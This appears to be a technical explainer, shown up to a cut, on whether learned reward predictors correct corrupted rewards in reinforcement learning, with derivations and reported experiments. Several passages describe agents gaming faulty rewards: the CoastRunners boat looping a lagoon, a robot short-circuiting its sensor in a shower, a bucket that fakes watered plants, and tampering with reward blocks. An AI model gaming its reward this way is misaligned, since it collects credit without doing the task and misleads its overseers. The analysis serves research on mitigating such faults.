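# What a learned reward predictor can and cannot correct when the training reward is wrong

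## What is a learned reward predictor, and in what ways can a reward be wrong?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward in future. The designers do not specify the behaviour they want directly, so the agent learns about its task only through the reward. Rewards can be wrong because sensors drift, programs contain bugs and human judges make mistakes. One common remedy is to fit a function, called a reward predictor, to the rewards received so far and train the agent on the predictor's output instead. Whether this works depends heavily on how the rewards are wrong.

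### States, actions, rewards and policies

Suppose a robot cleans a small flat. At each time step it is in a state s, such as which room it is in, and takes an action a, such as vacuuming or driving to the next room. A sensor in the dust container measures how much dirt the robot picks up in that step, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that reading is the reward. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The usual mathematical model of this setup is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R(s, a), and transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

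A good policy earns reward over time, not just now. The quantity to maximise is the return, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines as the sum of rewards from the present onward, each shrunk by a discount factor γ for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Most environments involve chance, so we compare policies by their expected return, the average of G over everything that might happen. Suppose crumbs keep falling on the kitchen floor, so the robot earns 0.8 at every step forever by vacuuming there. With γ = 0.9, its return is 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8. Standing in the shower picks up no dirt and has a return of 0, so the robot should clean the kitchen.

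*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In the example flat, the shower now has a return of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 according to the sensor, compared with 8 for the kitchen. A learning algorithm that works perfectly will therefore send the robot to the shower and keep it there. Its regret, meaning how much less true reward it collects than the best policy would, is 8, because the shower gives no true reward.

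### How a reward predictor works

Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out the method in a simple form. The agent acts for a while under its current policy, and the algorithm records what state it was in, what it did and what reward arrived. Call the observed reward r̂. The algorithm then fits a function f to these records by ordinary regression, adjusting f to make the average of

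(r̂ − f(s, a))²

as small as possible. Then comes the substitution. Many algorithms learn by nudging an estimate V(s) of the return from a state towards the target r̂ + γV(s′), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. With a predictor in place the target becomes f(s, a) + γV(s′). The agent goes on acting, new records come in, and both the predictor and the policy keep changing together.

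If the flat has only a handful of states and actions, f can be a table, and the best entry for each state-action pair is the mean of the rewards observed there. Larger problems need a neural network, which also generalizes between similar pairs, so a reward observed in one corner of the kitchen changes the prediction for the next corner. The designers choose the predictor's inputs. Romoff and colleagues point out that some simulated robots are penalized for using large motor forces, and a predictor that receives only the state will have difficulty learning a penalty that depends on the action. They found the state alone adequate in Atari games. Whatever its inputs, the predictor learns about the reward only from the observed rewards that it replaces.

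A reward predictor predicts one step's reward, whereas a value function, such as V above, predicts the whole return. When the robot is in the hallway, one step from the kitchen, driving to the kitchen picks up no dirt, so a correct reward predictor outputs 0 for that step. The value of the hallway is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 if the robot's policy is to go on and clean. That value depends on the policy, while the reward for the step is 0 under any policy. Some methods use both. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) fit a reward function by regression and keep it separate from their value function. They score a candidate policy by adding up predicted rewards for some number of steps and using the value function to estimate the rest of the return.

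The other neighbour is the reward model used in training language models. There the state is usually a prompt and the action a complete answer, and no sensor measures how good the answer was. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) puts the contrast with the standard setting, the true reward function is unknown and the system has to learn it from human feedback. The usual feedback is a comparison: a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard recipe, in which the model assigns each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

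σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A reward model is trained to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt would fit the data equally well. A reward predictor is trained to match specific numbers, so its outputs can't be shifted this way. The literature uses the terms more loosely (Opryshko and colleagues also call their regression a reward model), but the two functions learn from different evidence, which can be wrong in different ways.

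### True reward and observed reward

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the reward reaching the algorithm is the reward the designers meant. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, call this the secure feedback assumption, and they doubt that it will hold in important applications, above all where people supply the feedback. Dropping it means keeping two rewards apart. Everitt and colleagues do so with a corrupt reward MDP, or CRMDP, which is an ordinary MDP with one extra part:

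⟨S, A, 𝓡, T, Ṙ, C⟩

S and A are the states and actions, 𝓡 is a finite set of possible rewards between 0 and 1, and T gives the transitions. Ṙ, with a dot, is the true reward function, the one that expresses what the designers want. C is the corruption function. It takes a state and the true reward there and gives back the reward that the agent observes, marked with a hat:

R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s))

C turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves it unchanged in the kitchen, where the sensor works. The agent receives R̂ without knowing Ṙ or C, and the problem is to get a high true reward Ṙ.

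Everitt and colleagues attach rewards to states alone, but they note that this makes little formal difference, since a larger set of states can include the action. For a predictor that works on state-action pairs, we can therefore write C(s, a, ṙ), where ṙ is the true reward of the pair. Their C is also a fixed function, so the same state and true reward always produce the same observed reward, which rules out a noisy sensor. To include such noise, Romoff and colleagues make the observed reward a random variable whose distribution depends on the state, the action and the next state.

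The definition does not restrict C. Everitt and colleagues prove that without any assumption about the corruption, no agent can be guaranteed to do well. Any such guarantee therefore requires an assumption about what kind of error is present.

### Four kinds of reward error

The mildest error is *random noise*, which averages to zero for every state-action pair. The dirt sensor might read 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8 for the same stretch of kitchen floor, but its errors don't lean high or low in any room or for any action. Romoff and colleagues simulate this by adding to each reward a random number from a bell curve centred on zero. All the other errors here can have a nonzero average for some pairs. Such errors are *systematic corruption*, and taking more samples does not remove them.

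A sensor may also make *errors that depend only on the true reward's value*. For example, a cheaper robot might have a sensor that reads 1 for dirt and 0 for none, but misses real dirt 30% of the time and registers dirt that is not there 10% of the time, in every room. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) describes sensors like this by their flip rates, here 0.3 and 0.1. For rewards with more than two levels, it uses a confusion matrix, a table of the chance that each true level appears as each observed level. The cheaper robot's sensor reads 0.7 on average when the true reward is 1 and 0.1 when it is 0, so the error does not average to zero. However, for a given true reward, the error does not depend on the room or the action, and dirt still reads higher on average than no dirt. The same description also covers harsher cases, including an adversary who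 reverses every reading.

The shower is a *fixed fault tied to certain states*. Kitchen readings are always right and shower readings are always wrong. The shower and a spotless hallway both have a true reward of 0 but produce different observed rewards. This kind of fault can occur without broken equipment. The best-known real case is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the score, on the assumption that a high score meant a well-run race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20% higher than human players. The score counter worked as programmed, but the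 reward in the lagoon was wrong given what the designers wanted. Everitt and colleagues model this as corruption, with observed and true rewards that agree over most of the course, but a high observed reward and a true reward of 0 in the loop.

Finally, in *reward tampering*, the agent's own actions corrupt the process that produces the reward. Kumar and colleagues built a simulated world where the reward is stored as the distance between two blocks along one axis, and the blocks sit in the same room as the agent. Pushing one block falsifies the current reading, while pushing the other falsifies the readings from then on, because all later values are set from that block's original position. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) separates interference with the reward function itself from interference with its inputs, which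 is called input tampering. Opryshko and colleagues test a case of input tampering in a gardening task with a bucket that makes every square look like a watered tomato plant. The agent can use the bucket to get full reward without watering the garden or changing the reward function.

An agent can reach a fixed fault through its own action, as the robot does when it walks into the shower. The action is tampering only if it changes the reward process, rather than taking the agent somewhere the process was already faulty. If the robot leaves the shower and the short circuit clears, the sensor works again. If the robot has bent the sensor's wiring, it gets false readings in the kitchen too, so vacuuming the same floor earns 0.8 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday. Tampering can also be described as a fixed fault if the wiring is counted as part of the state. The CRMDP treats a hijacked reward channel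 this way, as a set of states where the observed reward is far from the true one. But a real predictor uses the state description its designers give it, which may well leave out the wiring.

### Why a predictor looked promising

A learned reward predictor is appealing partly because it averages many noisy readings, and an average is steadier than a single reading, which can send a learning algorithm in the wrong direction. On four simulated robot tasks with bell-curve noise, Romoff and colleagues compared their predictor with the better of two ordinary training methods, measuring differences as a percentage of that method's lead over random behaviour. The predictor scored about 8% lower with no noise, but 29% higher on average at the lowest noise level and 176% higher at the highest. One task's 494% gain accounts for much of the last figure, but the other three also improved, by 25% to 151%.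 The predictor is also appealing because it requires only a small change to existing algorithms.

Romoff and colleagues name misspecified goals among the causes of corrupt reward and define corruption much as the CRMDP does, but their experiments are narrower. Besides adding the bell-curve noise, they replaced some rewards with random numbers between −1 and 1 in some runs and with 0 in others. Both replacements shrink the average reward by the same factor everywhere, so the error depends only on the true reward's value. These errors are mild because they don't change the ranking of policies, and none of the tests included a case like the shower. In *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2024) say that reward estimation of this sort assumes an error that leaves the best policy unchanged.

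In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training a reward model on user feedback and described this as "a one-stop solution" to a whole class of problems in which an agent's incentives differ from its designers' intentions. They expected a better reward model to deal with cases like the boat race, at least in principle, but thought that tampering might instead require better protection for the software, the hardware and the feedback. Their argument relies on the user to provide new information about what is wanted. A predictor fitted to the observed reward gets no such information, so if the sensor in the shower reads 1, the predictor is trained on 1.

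Learned reward predictors have a good record of correcting noise and a reputation for correcting corrupted rewards in general. Which of these four kinds of error do they correct: random noise, errors that depend only on the true reward's value, fixed faults, or tampering?

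## What does regression on state-action pairs do to a wrong reward?

A reward predictor trained with squared error converges to the average training reward for each state-action pair. It therefore removes random noise, which averages to zero, but learns the mean of any systematic corruption as part of the reward.

### The derivation

Split the observed reward into three parts:

r̂ = R(s, a) + b(s, a) + η

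R(s, a) is the true reward. The bias b(s, a) is the average error for that state-action pair, and η is the remaining error, which averages to zero for every pair. This split requires almost no assumptions about the error, because b is defined as its mean. In the flat, b is 0 for vacuuming the kitchen and 1 for standing in the shower.

Now take one pair and let f be the predictor's output for it. The gap between the observed reward and the prediction is (R + b − f) + η. If we square this gap and average it, the cross term drops out because η averages to zero, which leaves

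E[(r̂ − f)²] = (R + b − f)² + Var(η)

The second term doesn't depend on f, so regression can at most bring the first term to zero, which happens at f = R + b. In a table, the entry for the pair approaches R + b as samples accumulate, and how often the agent visits the pair affects only how fast it gets there. A neural network has the same target, though a network too small to represent R + b will fit common pairs better than rare ones.

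In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict rewards in a synthetic control task and found that its squared error on new transitions nearly halved each time they doubled the number of reward samples. The rewards in that test were correct. With biased rewards, the same procedure would converge on R + b, the true reward plus the bias.

What does this do to the agent? For any policy π, the expected return computed from the raw observed rewards is

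E[Σ γᵗ r̂ₜ] = E[Σ γᵗ (R(sₜ, aₜ) + b(sₜ, aₜ))] = E[Σ γᵗ f(sₜ, aₜ)]

where the averages run over everything that might happen under π. The first step averages each reward over the noise at the state and action where it arrived, and the second substitutes f for R + b. So every policy has the same expected return under the fitted predictor as under the raw reward. The ranking of policies is the same too, and so is the policy at the top. The shower is still worth 10 and the kitchen 8.

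Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines r(s, a) as the mean reward that follows a state-action pair, and a policy's value depends on the rewards only through that mean. A least-squares predictor estimates r(s, a) for the training reward, which may not be the reward the designers wanted.

The argument holds only if the distribution of the error for a given state-action pair does not depend on the policy. Bent sensor wiring breaks this condition, because no single f(s, a) fits the kitchen readings from both before and after the damage. The predictor must also receive the action. A predictor that receives only the state converges to the average reward over the actions the current policy takes there, so it assigns good and bad actions the same reward. The result is also specific to squared error. Minimizing absolute error, for instance, leads to the median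 instead of the mean.

### Averaging can make the wrong choice more certain

Suppose a robot has two actions, and its decisions don't affect later ones, so there are no future rewards to discount. Doing its task has a true reward of 0.6, which the algorithm receives with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. Pressing its reward sensor has a true reward of 0, but the sensor always reads 1 when pressed. The bias b is therefore 0 for the task and 1 for pressing.

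If the robot judges each action on one sample, the task looks better whenever the noise exceeds 0.4, which happens 34.5% of the time. Averaging N samples divides the noise's standard deviation by √N. With 100 samples it is 0.1, so the task looks better only if the average noise is more than four standard deviations above zero, which happens about 0.003% of the time. The right-hand column of the table gives the corresponding chances for a sensor that works correctly and reads 0 when the robot presses it.

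| Samples averaged | Task looks better, faulty sensor | Task looks better, sound sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.5% | 72.6% |
| 10 | 10.3% | 97.1% |
| 25 | 2.3% | 99.87% |
| 100 | 0.003% | over 99.9999% |

In both columns, averaging makes the choice follow the means more reliably, which helps only if the means are in the right order. With the faulty sensor, the robot's average true reward per decision falls from about 0.21 with one sample to almost zero with 100.

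Noise doesn't protect the robot, because the 34.5% is luck and doesn't last. An agent that learns from raw rewards also averages them, since each update moves its estimates only part of the way towards the latest reward, so it also ends up pressing the sensor, but later.

We can see the same thing in the direction of learning. Let p be the probability that the policy presses the sensor. The true expected reward is 0.6(1 − p), which falls as p rises. The bias adds p, so the observed expected reward is 0.6 + 0.4p, and training pushes p towards 1.

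Timor and colleagues prove a general version of this for REINFORCE, a classic algorithm that runs the policy K times and estimates from those runs how to change the policy so that its return rises fastest. That direction is the policy gradient. If the noise averages to zero and is independent from step to step, the estimate is still right on average. The noise adds some variance, but the bound on the addition shrinks in proportion to 1/K. With a bias b(s, a), the expected squared error of the estimate is

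V/K + ‖∇B‖²

Here V is the variance of an estimate from a single run, B is the expected discounted sum of the bias that the policy collects, and ∇B is the direction in which B grows fastest. More runs shrink the first term but do not change the second. In the two-action example, the true gradient with respect to p is −0.6 and the bias contributes +1, so the estimate converges to +0.4, which has the wrong sign.

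When the errors in paid feedback are pure noise, quantity can make up for accuracy. If some of the noise cannot be removed at any price, Timor and colleagues show that their bound on the added variance is lowest when the designers buy the cheapest labels and spend the savings on more runs. But if the cheap labels are biased, the extra runs only produce a more precise estimate of the wrong gradient.

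A small bias does only limited damage, though. If b is never larger than β in either direction, no policy's return can be off by more than β/(1 − γ). An agent that picks the best-looking policy therefore has a regret of at most 2β/(1 − γ), since the best policy might look worse than it is by β/(1 − γ) and a bad one might look better by the same amount. With γ = 0.9, a sensor whose average error never exceeds 0.01 causes a regret of at most 0.2, compared with a return of 8 for cleaning the kitchen. In the shower β is 1, so the bound is 20, which is uninformative when true returns lie between 0 and 10.

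### Errors that leave the ranking of policies unchanged

Some biases do no harm whatever their size. The usual condition, which Chen and colleagues give as an example of what Romoff and colleagues' method needs, is that the expected observed reward is a positive multiple of the true reward plus a constant:

E[r̂ | s, a] = w₀R(s, a) + w₁, with w₀ > 0

In a task that never ends, a policy with true return G then has the observed return w₀G + w₁/(1 − γ). The second term is the same for every policy, so it does not change their ranking. If every reading in the flat were 0.5 too high, every policy's return would rise by 5 and the robot would still clean the kitchen. A predictor that reproduces this order-preserving error does no harm.

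The cheaper robot's sensor, with flip rates of 0.3 and 0.1, meets the condition because its average reading is 0.6R + 0.1. For any yes-or-no reward with flip rates e₊ (a true 1 read as 0) and e₋ (a true 0 read as 1), the multiple is w₀ = 1 − e₊ − e₋ and the constant is w₁ = e₋. The ranking therefore stays the same if the two flip rates add up to less than 1, and reverses if they add up to more than 1, as when an adversary flips every reading.

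With three or more reward levels, a sensor whose error depends only on the true reward's value can send the agent to the wrong room, even if higher true rewards always produce higher readings. Suppose the sensor reads true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 as 0, 0.9 and 1. One room yields a true reward of 0.5 at every step. Another yields 1 on 60% of steps and 0 on the rest, so it is better, with an average of 0.6. But the sensor's readings average 0.9 in the first room and 0.6 in the second.

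A bias can also differ from room to room and still be harmless. The best-known case is potential shaping. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) assigns every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Suppose a fault in the flat's sensor amounts to a potential of 1 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. Entering the kitchen then adds 0.9 to the reward, each further step there subtracts 0.1, and leaving subtracts 1. Driving in and straight out again gains nothing, because the loss of 1 comes one step later and is discounted to 0.9. Over an endless run, the discounted additions sum to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started.

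Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that, in a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ by potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates the result. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible next states without changing the mean reward for the state-action pair. It doesn't change the output of a predictor that receives only s and a, because that predictor outputs the mean. The shower fault is not one of these harmless differences, since it makes a policy worth 0 rank above one worth 8.

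### When episodes can end early

Adding a constant to every reward is harmless only if every policy collects it for the same length of time. Many tasks come in episodes that can end early, for example when a walking robot falls over, and the usual convention is that nothing more arrives after the end. In an episode of T steps, the constant contributes

w₁(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

which depends on T. A positive constant rewards the agent for dragging things out, and a negative one rewards it for finishing quickly. The *Finite Markov Decision Processes* chapter leaves this as an exercise for the reader, using the example of running a maze.

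A sensor error that is the same for every state and action can still reverse which behavior ranks higher. Suppose the cleaning robot also has a docking action that ends its shift at once and picks up no dirt. With an accurate sensor, cleaning the kitchen forever is worth 8 and docking is worth 0. If every reading is too low by exactly 1, cleaning earns −0.2 per step, or −2 in total, while docking earns −1 once and then nothing, so the robot docks.

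Adding w₁ to every reward is the same as potential shaping with Φ = −w₁/(1 − γ) in every state. As *Calculus on MDPs* shows, shaping changes the return from G to G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s_T is the final state. The term γᵀΦ(s_T) vanishes if the episode never ends. If the episode ends, the term remains, and its size depends on when the policy ends the episode.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes two simple examples. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state and end the episode. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. The rewards differ only by a constant, but the best policy is to keep going in the first task and to end the episode as soon as possible in the second.

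The problem has appeared in imitation learning, where the reward comes from a classifier trained to distinguish an expert's moves from the agent's. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, point out that one common formula for this reward is always positive and another is always negative. Because the return after an episode ends is set to zero, the first formula rewards the agent for staying alive and the second rewards it for ending early, whatever the classifier has learned. In their three-state example, the expert goes straight to the goal in two steps. With the positive formula and γ = 0.99, the expert's path has a return of about 0.77, while a path that doubles back once before reaching the goal has a return of about 1.06. To correct this, they also learn a reward for the end state from the expert's data instead of leaving it at zero.

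Wang and colleagues provide the clearest example with corrupted rewards, although they present it as a test of noise. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns +1 for each step until the pole falls or 200 steps have passed. They flipped the reward to −1 with a fixed probability e, which makes the average reward 1 − 2e per step. At a flip rate of 10%, that average is 0.8, and five standard algorithms kept the pole up for between 98 and 188 steps on average. At 70%, the average reward is −0.4, and the same algorithms kept the pole up for between 12 and 57 steps. When the average reward is negative, dropping the pole early is the better policy, because the expected total reward, before discounting, is −4 for ten steps and −80 for 200.

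In the same task, Wang and colleagues also tried a simple version of the reward predictor, replacing each noisy reward with a sample mean. These agents had large regret and generally did not reach the best policy. This fits the derivation, at least at the higher flip rates. Averaging many rewards gives a better estimate of −0.4 than a single reward does, but a reward of −0.4 leads the agent to drop the pole.

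### What the predictor gains by removing noise

If a predictor leaves every policy's expected return where it was, its benefit has to come from faster and steadier learning. This was the aim of Romoff and colleagues, who introduced the method. Their argument concerns the variance of the learning target r̂ + γV(s′), which is

Var[r̂] + Var[γV(s′)] + 2Cov[r̂, γV(s′)]

If the algorithm replaces r̂ with the mean of N rewards observed in the same state, the first term becomes Var[r̂]/N. With 100 samples, the reward contributes 1% as much variance as before. The basic version of the argument assumes zero covariance, meaning that once we know the current state, the reward carries no information about the value of the next state.

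If the covariance isn't zero, a predictor can make things worse. Romoff and colleagues show that with a very large N, it lowers the variance only when

Var[r̂] > −2Cov[r̂, γV(s′)]

The condition fails when high rewards tend to come with poor next states. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a reward of 1 and a next state worth 0, or to a reward of 0 and a next state worth 1 after discounting. The target computed from the raw reward is always 1. If a predictor replaces the reward with its mean of 0.5, the target becomes either 0.5 or 1.5, which adds variance. Giving the predictor the next state as an input fixes this, because it can then output 1 or 0 depending on which next state occurred.

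The first test was a chain of five states that the agent crossed from left to right. In each state it received either a fixed reward (1, 2 or 5, depending on the version) or nothing, with equal probability. Over 100 episodes, the value estimates were more accurate with the sample mean than with the raw rewards, even at high learning rates, where each new target moves the estimate a long way. The agent had no choices to make, so the test measured the accuracy of the values and not the quality of a policy.

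The larger tests used four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo and six Atari games. Romoff and colleagues compared their predictor with a standard algorithm and with a version of it that learns to predict rewards as a side task but doesn't train on the predictions. They report the gain as

(predictor's score − best baseline's score) / |best baseline's score − random policy's score|

A gain of 100% therefore means that the predictor's lead over the better baseline was as large as that baseline's distance from random behaviour. It does not mean that the score doubled. On the robots, this is the measure behind the 8% loss without noise and the 176% average gain at a noise level of 0.4, the standard deviation of the bell curve. The raw scores at that noise level are easier to interpret:

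| Task | Random policy | Best baseline, no noise | Best baseline, noisy | Predictor, noisy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 17 | 1,992 | 1,188 | 1,580 | 33% |
| Walker2d | 2 | 2,672 | 400 | 1,000 | 151% |
| HalfCheetah | −272 | 1,463 | −131 | 563 | 494% |
| Reacher | −43.1 | −6.4 | −29.1 | −25.7 | 25% |
| Breakout (Atari) | 1.7 | 275 | 10.9 | 210 | 2,153% |
| Pong (Atari) | −20.7 | 9.95 | −20.4 | −20.3 | 32% |

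The largest percentage gains come from tasks where noise had ruined the baseline, so the improvement is divided by a small number. Some of these improvements are real, as in Breakout, where the baseline scored almost nothing and the agent trained with the predictor kept about three quarters of the noise-free score. In Pong, the 32% gain is a tenth of a point, and both agents lost by nearly the maximum margin.

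The most striking average in the robot tests, a gain of 557%, needs the same care. It comes from the test in which Romoff and colleagues replaced 40% of the rewards with random numbers between −1 and 1. HalfCheetah gained 2,044%, while the other three robots gained 35%, 40% and 110%. On HalfCheetah, the predictor scored 368 and the better baseline scored −305, which is worse than random. The lead of 673 points is substantial, but the percentage is so high because the formula divides that lead by a gap of 33.

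Across the Atari games, the average change was a 9% loss without noise, a 13% gain at the lowest level of Gaussian noise, and a 633% gain at the highest. Randomly replacing 30% of the rewards gave an average gain of 286%. These figures are less precise than those for the robots because they come from three training runs per setting rather than ten. Gains were smaller when rewards were replaced with zero, reaching 43% on Atari with three quarters of the rewards missing. On the robots, the average change was small until 90% were missing.

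Without noise, training on the predicted reward does worse because the predictor has to learn the reward first. Romoff and colleagues found that training occasionally failed completely when the predictor started out badly, so they mixed its output with the raw reward during an early phase. The predictor's inputs also mattered a great deal. The robot results come from a predictor that received the state, the action and the next state. On Reacher without noise, where part of the reward depends on the action, training with a predictor that received only the state produced a score of −99.9, far below the random policy.

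All the noise in these experiments was order-preserving, with w₀ = 1 for the bell-curve noise and w₀ = 1 − ε when Romoff and colleagues replaced a fraction ε of the rewards. The smallest w₀ they tested was 0.05, when 95% of the rewards were missing. The constant w₁ was always zero, so even episodes that ended early couldn't change the ranking of policies. The experiments give good evidence that a predictor can speed up learning under noise, but they didn't test errors that favour the wrong policy.

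Chen and colleagues later tested the method on the same four robots with stronger Gaussian noise (standard deviations from 1 to 2), and the predictor helped less. On Hopper it averaged 2,709, against 2,699 for the plain algorithm, and on HalfCheetah 2,872 against 2,736. On Reacher it did worse, at −17.0 against −10.1. The noise barely affected their plain algorithm on Hopper and HalfCheetah, whereas the scores of Romoff and colleagues' baselines had collapsed on HalfCheetah under much weaker noise. The gain from a predictor seems to depend heavily on how much the rest of the training setup already averages out the noise.

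Chen and colleagues also tested errors that can change the best policy. They divided the range of rewards into 6, 10 or 16 intervals and randomly moved between 10% and 70% of the rewards into other intervals. On average, the predictor did about as well as the algorithm without one. They suggest that the benefit of lower variance sometimes outweighs the difficulty of learning the reward and sometimes doesn't. But even a predictor that fit the rewards perfectly from the start would not have helped where the error changed the best policy, because it would rank the same wrong policy first.

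## Can another loss or a model of the noise recover the true reward?

A predictor trained with squared error learns the average observed reward, including the average error. Designers can try to avoid this by fitting a different statistic, such as the median, or by modeling the sensor's errors and correcting for them. Each approach recovers the true reward exactly under certain assumptions about the noise, but the corrupted rewards alone can't show whether those assumptions hold.

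### Mean, median and mode

The statistic that a predictor learns depends on its loss, the quantity that training minimizes. For the readings of a single state-action pair, squared error is smallest when the prediction f is their mean, and absolute error, |r̂ − f|, is smallest when f is their median. Raising f slightly increases the absolute error for every reading below f and reduces it equally for every reading above f, so the total stops falling once half the readings lie on each side. Designers can also treat the possible readings as categories and train a classifier, which learns how often each reading occurs. If the predictor then outputs the most frequent reading, its output is the mode.

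Suppose the possible rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Action X has a true reward of 1, which the sensor reads as 1 with probability 0.6 and as 0 with probability 0.4. Action Y has a true reward of 0, which the sensor reads as 0 with probability 0.6 and as 2 with probability 0.4. The table shows what each predictor would learn from unlimited data at this 40% error rate and at a 60% error rate.

| Predictor learns | X, 40% errors | Y, 40% errors | X, 60% errors | Y, 60% errors |
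|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Median | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Mode | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

At a 40% error rate, the mean ranks Y above X, while the median and the mode recover both true rewards exactly. At 60%, all three rank Y above X, the median and mode by a wider margin than the mean.

The median and the mode recover the true reward under different conditions. The mode is correct when the true reward is read more often than any other single value, so it can be correct even when more than half of the readings are wrong, if the errors are spread over several values. For example, if a true reward of 0 is read as 0 40% of the time, as 1 30% of the time and as 2 30% of the time, the mode is 0 but the median is 1. The median is correct when less than half of the readings are below the true reward and less than half are above it. If a true reward of 1 is read as 1 only 20% of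 the time, and as 0 and 2 40% of the time each, the median is still 1 but the mode is wrong.

The median and mode also discard random variation in the true reward, not just sensor error. Suppose a perfect sensor reads 1 on 40% of the robot's passes under the sofa, because crumbs are there 40% of the time, and 0 otherwise. In the hallway it reads 0.2 on every pass. The sofa is the better place to clean, with an average of 0.4, but its median and mode are 0, so a robot trained on either would clean the hallway. Losses that fit the median or mode therefore suit tasks where the predictor's inputs determine the true reward.

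In the shower, where the sensor always reads 1, the mean, median and mode are all 1.

### The distributional reward critic

Chen and colleagues' distributional reward critic uses the mode to correct rewards. It divides the range of possible rewards into equal intervals and trains a network to predict, from the state, the action and the next state, how likely the observed reward is to fall into each interval. It then shifts each observed reward by the distance between the interval it falls in and the most probable interval for that transition. With five intervals between 0 and 1, for example, an observed reward of 0.93 lies in the top interval. If the network gives the middle interval the highest probability, the critic moves the reward down by two intervals, to 0.53.

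The network's loss is a modified cross-entropy. Ordinary cross-entropy penalizes a classifier for giving a low probability to the interval that occurred, but it ignores how far apart the intervals are. Chen and colleagues multiply it by

1 + |ŷ − ỹ| / (n − 1)

where ŷ is the number of the most probable interval, ỹ the number of the observed one and n the number of intervals. An observation at the far end of the range from the prediction therefore counts double. This matters early in training, when an agent rarely does anything well and a classifier can reduce its loss by assigning every transition to the commonest interval. On the simulated robot HalfCheetah, the average score was 2,127 with the modified loss and 852 with the ordinary one.

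The number of intervals also has to suit the noise. In most of their tests, Chen and colleagues corrupted rewards by moving them a whole number of intervals up or down, so a critic with the same intervals can reverse the shift exactly. A critic with fewer intervals makes shifts of the wrong size, and one with many more needs more data. The loss rises as intervals are added, because finer intervals separate readings that coarser ones had lumped together, and then levels off near the number used in the noise. To find that number, the general version of the method trains several critics with different numbers of intervals, which vote on where the loss levels off. It estimates the range of rewards from the last 20 rounds of training, since poor early rewards would otherwise hide the improvement.

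Their robot tests with shifted rewards cover 48 settings. The basic critic, which is given the range and the number of intervals, scored best or within 5% of the best in 44 of them. The best baseline, Romoff and colleagues' predictor of the mean, did so in 11. The general version, which has to estimate both the range and the number of intervals, also did so in 44 settings in a separate comparison. This is strong evidence that changing the statistic can help where averaging doesn't.

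The formal problem assumes that the distribution of the observed reward depends only on the true reward. The correction relies more directly on the right interval being the most common, and the test conditions favoured this. At an error rate of 70% with six intervals, the right interval still gets 30% of the readings, while the other five would get 14% each if the errors were spread evenly. Chen and colleagues found that noise was harder to remove with fewer intervals, and attributed this to errors being spread less evenly. If a fault sent most readings to the same wrong interval, the critic's correction would fail with any number of intervals.

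### Correcting for known flip rates

If the designers know how often a sensor errs, they can recover the true average reward even where the right reading is not the commonest. For a yes-or-no reward R with flip rates e₊ (for a true 1) and e₋ (for a true 0), the average reading is

E[r̂ | R] = e₋ + (1 − e₊ − e₋)R

Solving for R suggests replacing each observed reward with

r_c = (r̂ − e₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

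The average corrected reward is (e₋ + (1 − e₊ − e₋)R − e₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋) = R, so the correction is unbiased. Individual corrected rewards can fall outside the range 0 to 1. For the cheaper robot's sensor, with flip rates of 0.3 and 0.1, a reading of 1 becomes 1.5 and a reading of 0 becomes about −0.17. When there is dirt, the average is 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1.

Wang and colleagues brought this correction to reinforcement learning from research on classifiers with noisy labels, and extended it to any finite number of reward levels. Let C be the confusion matrix, with one row for each true level, and let R now be the list of true levels. The corrected values must average to the right level in every row, so they solve C r_c = R, which gives

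r_c = C⁻¹R

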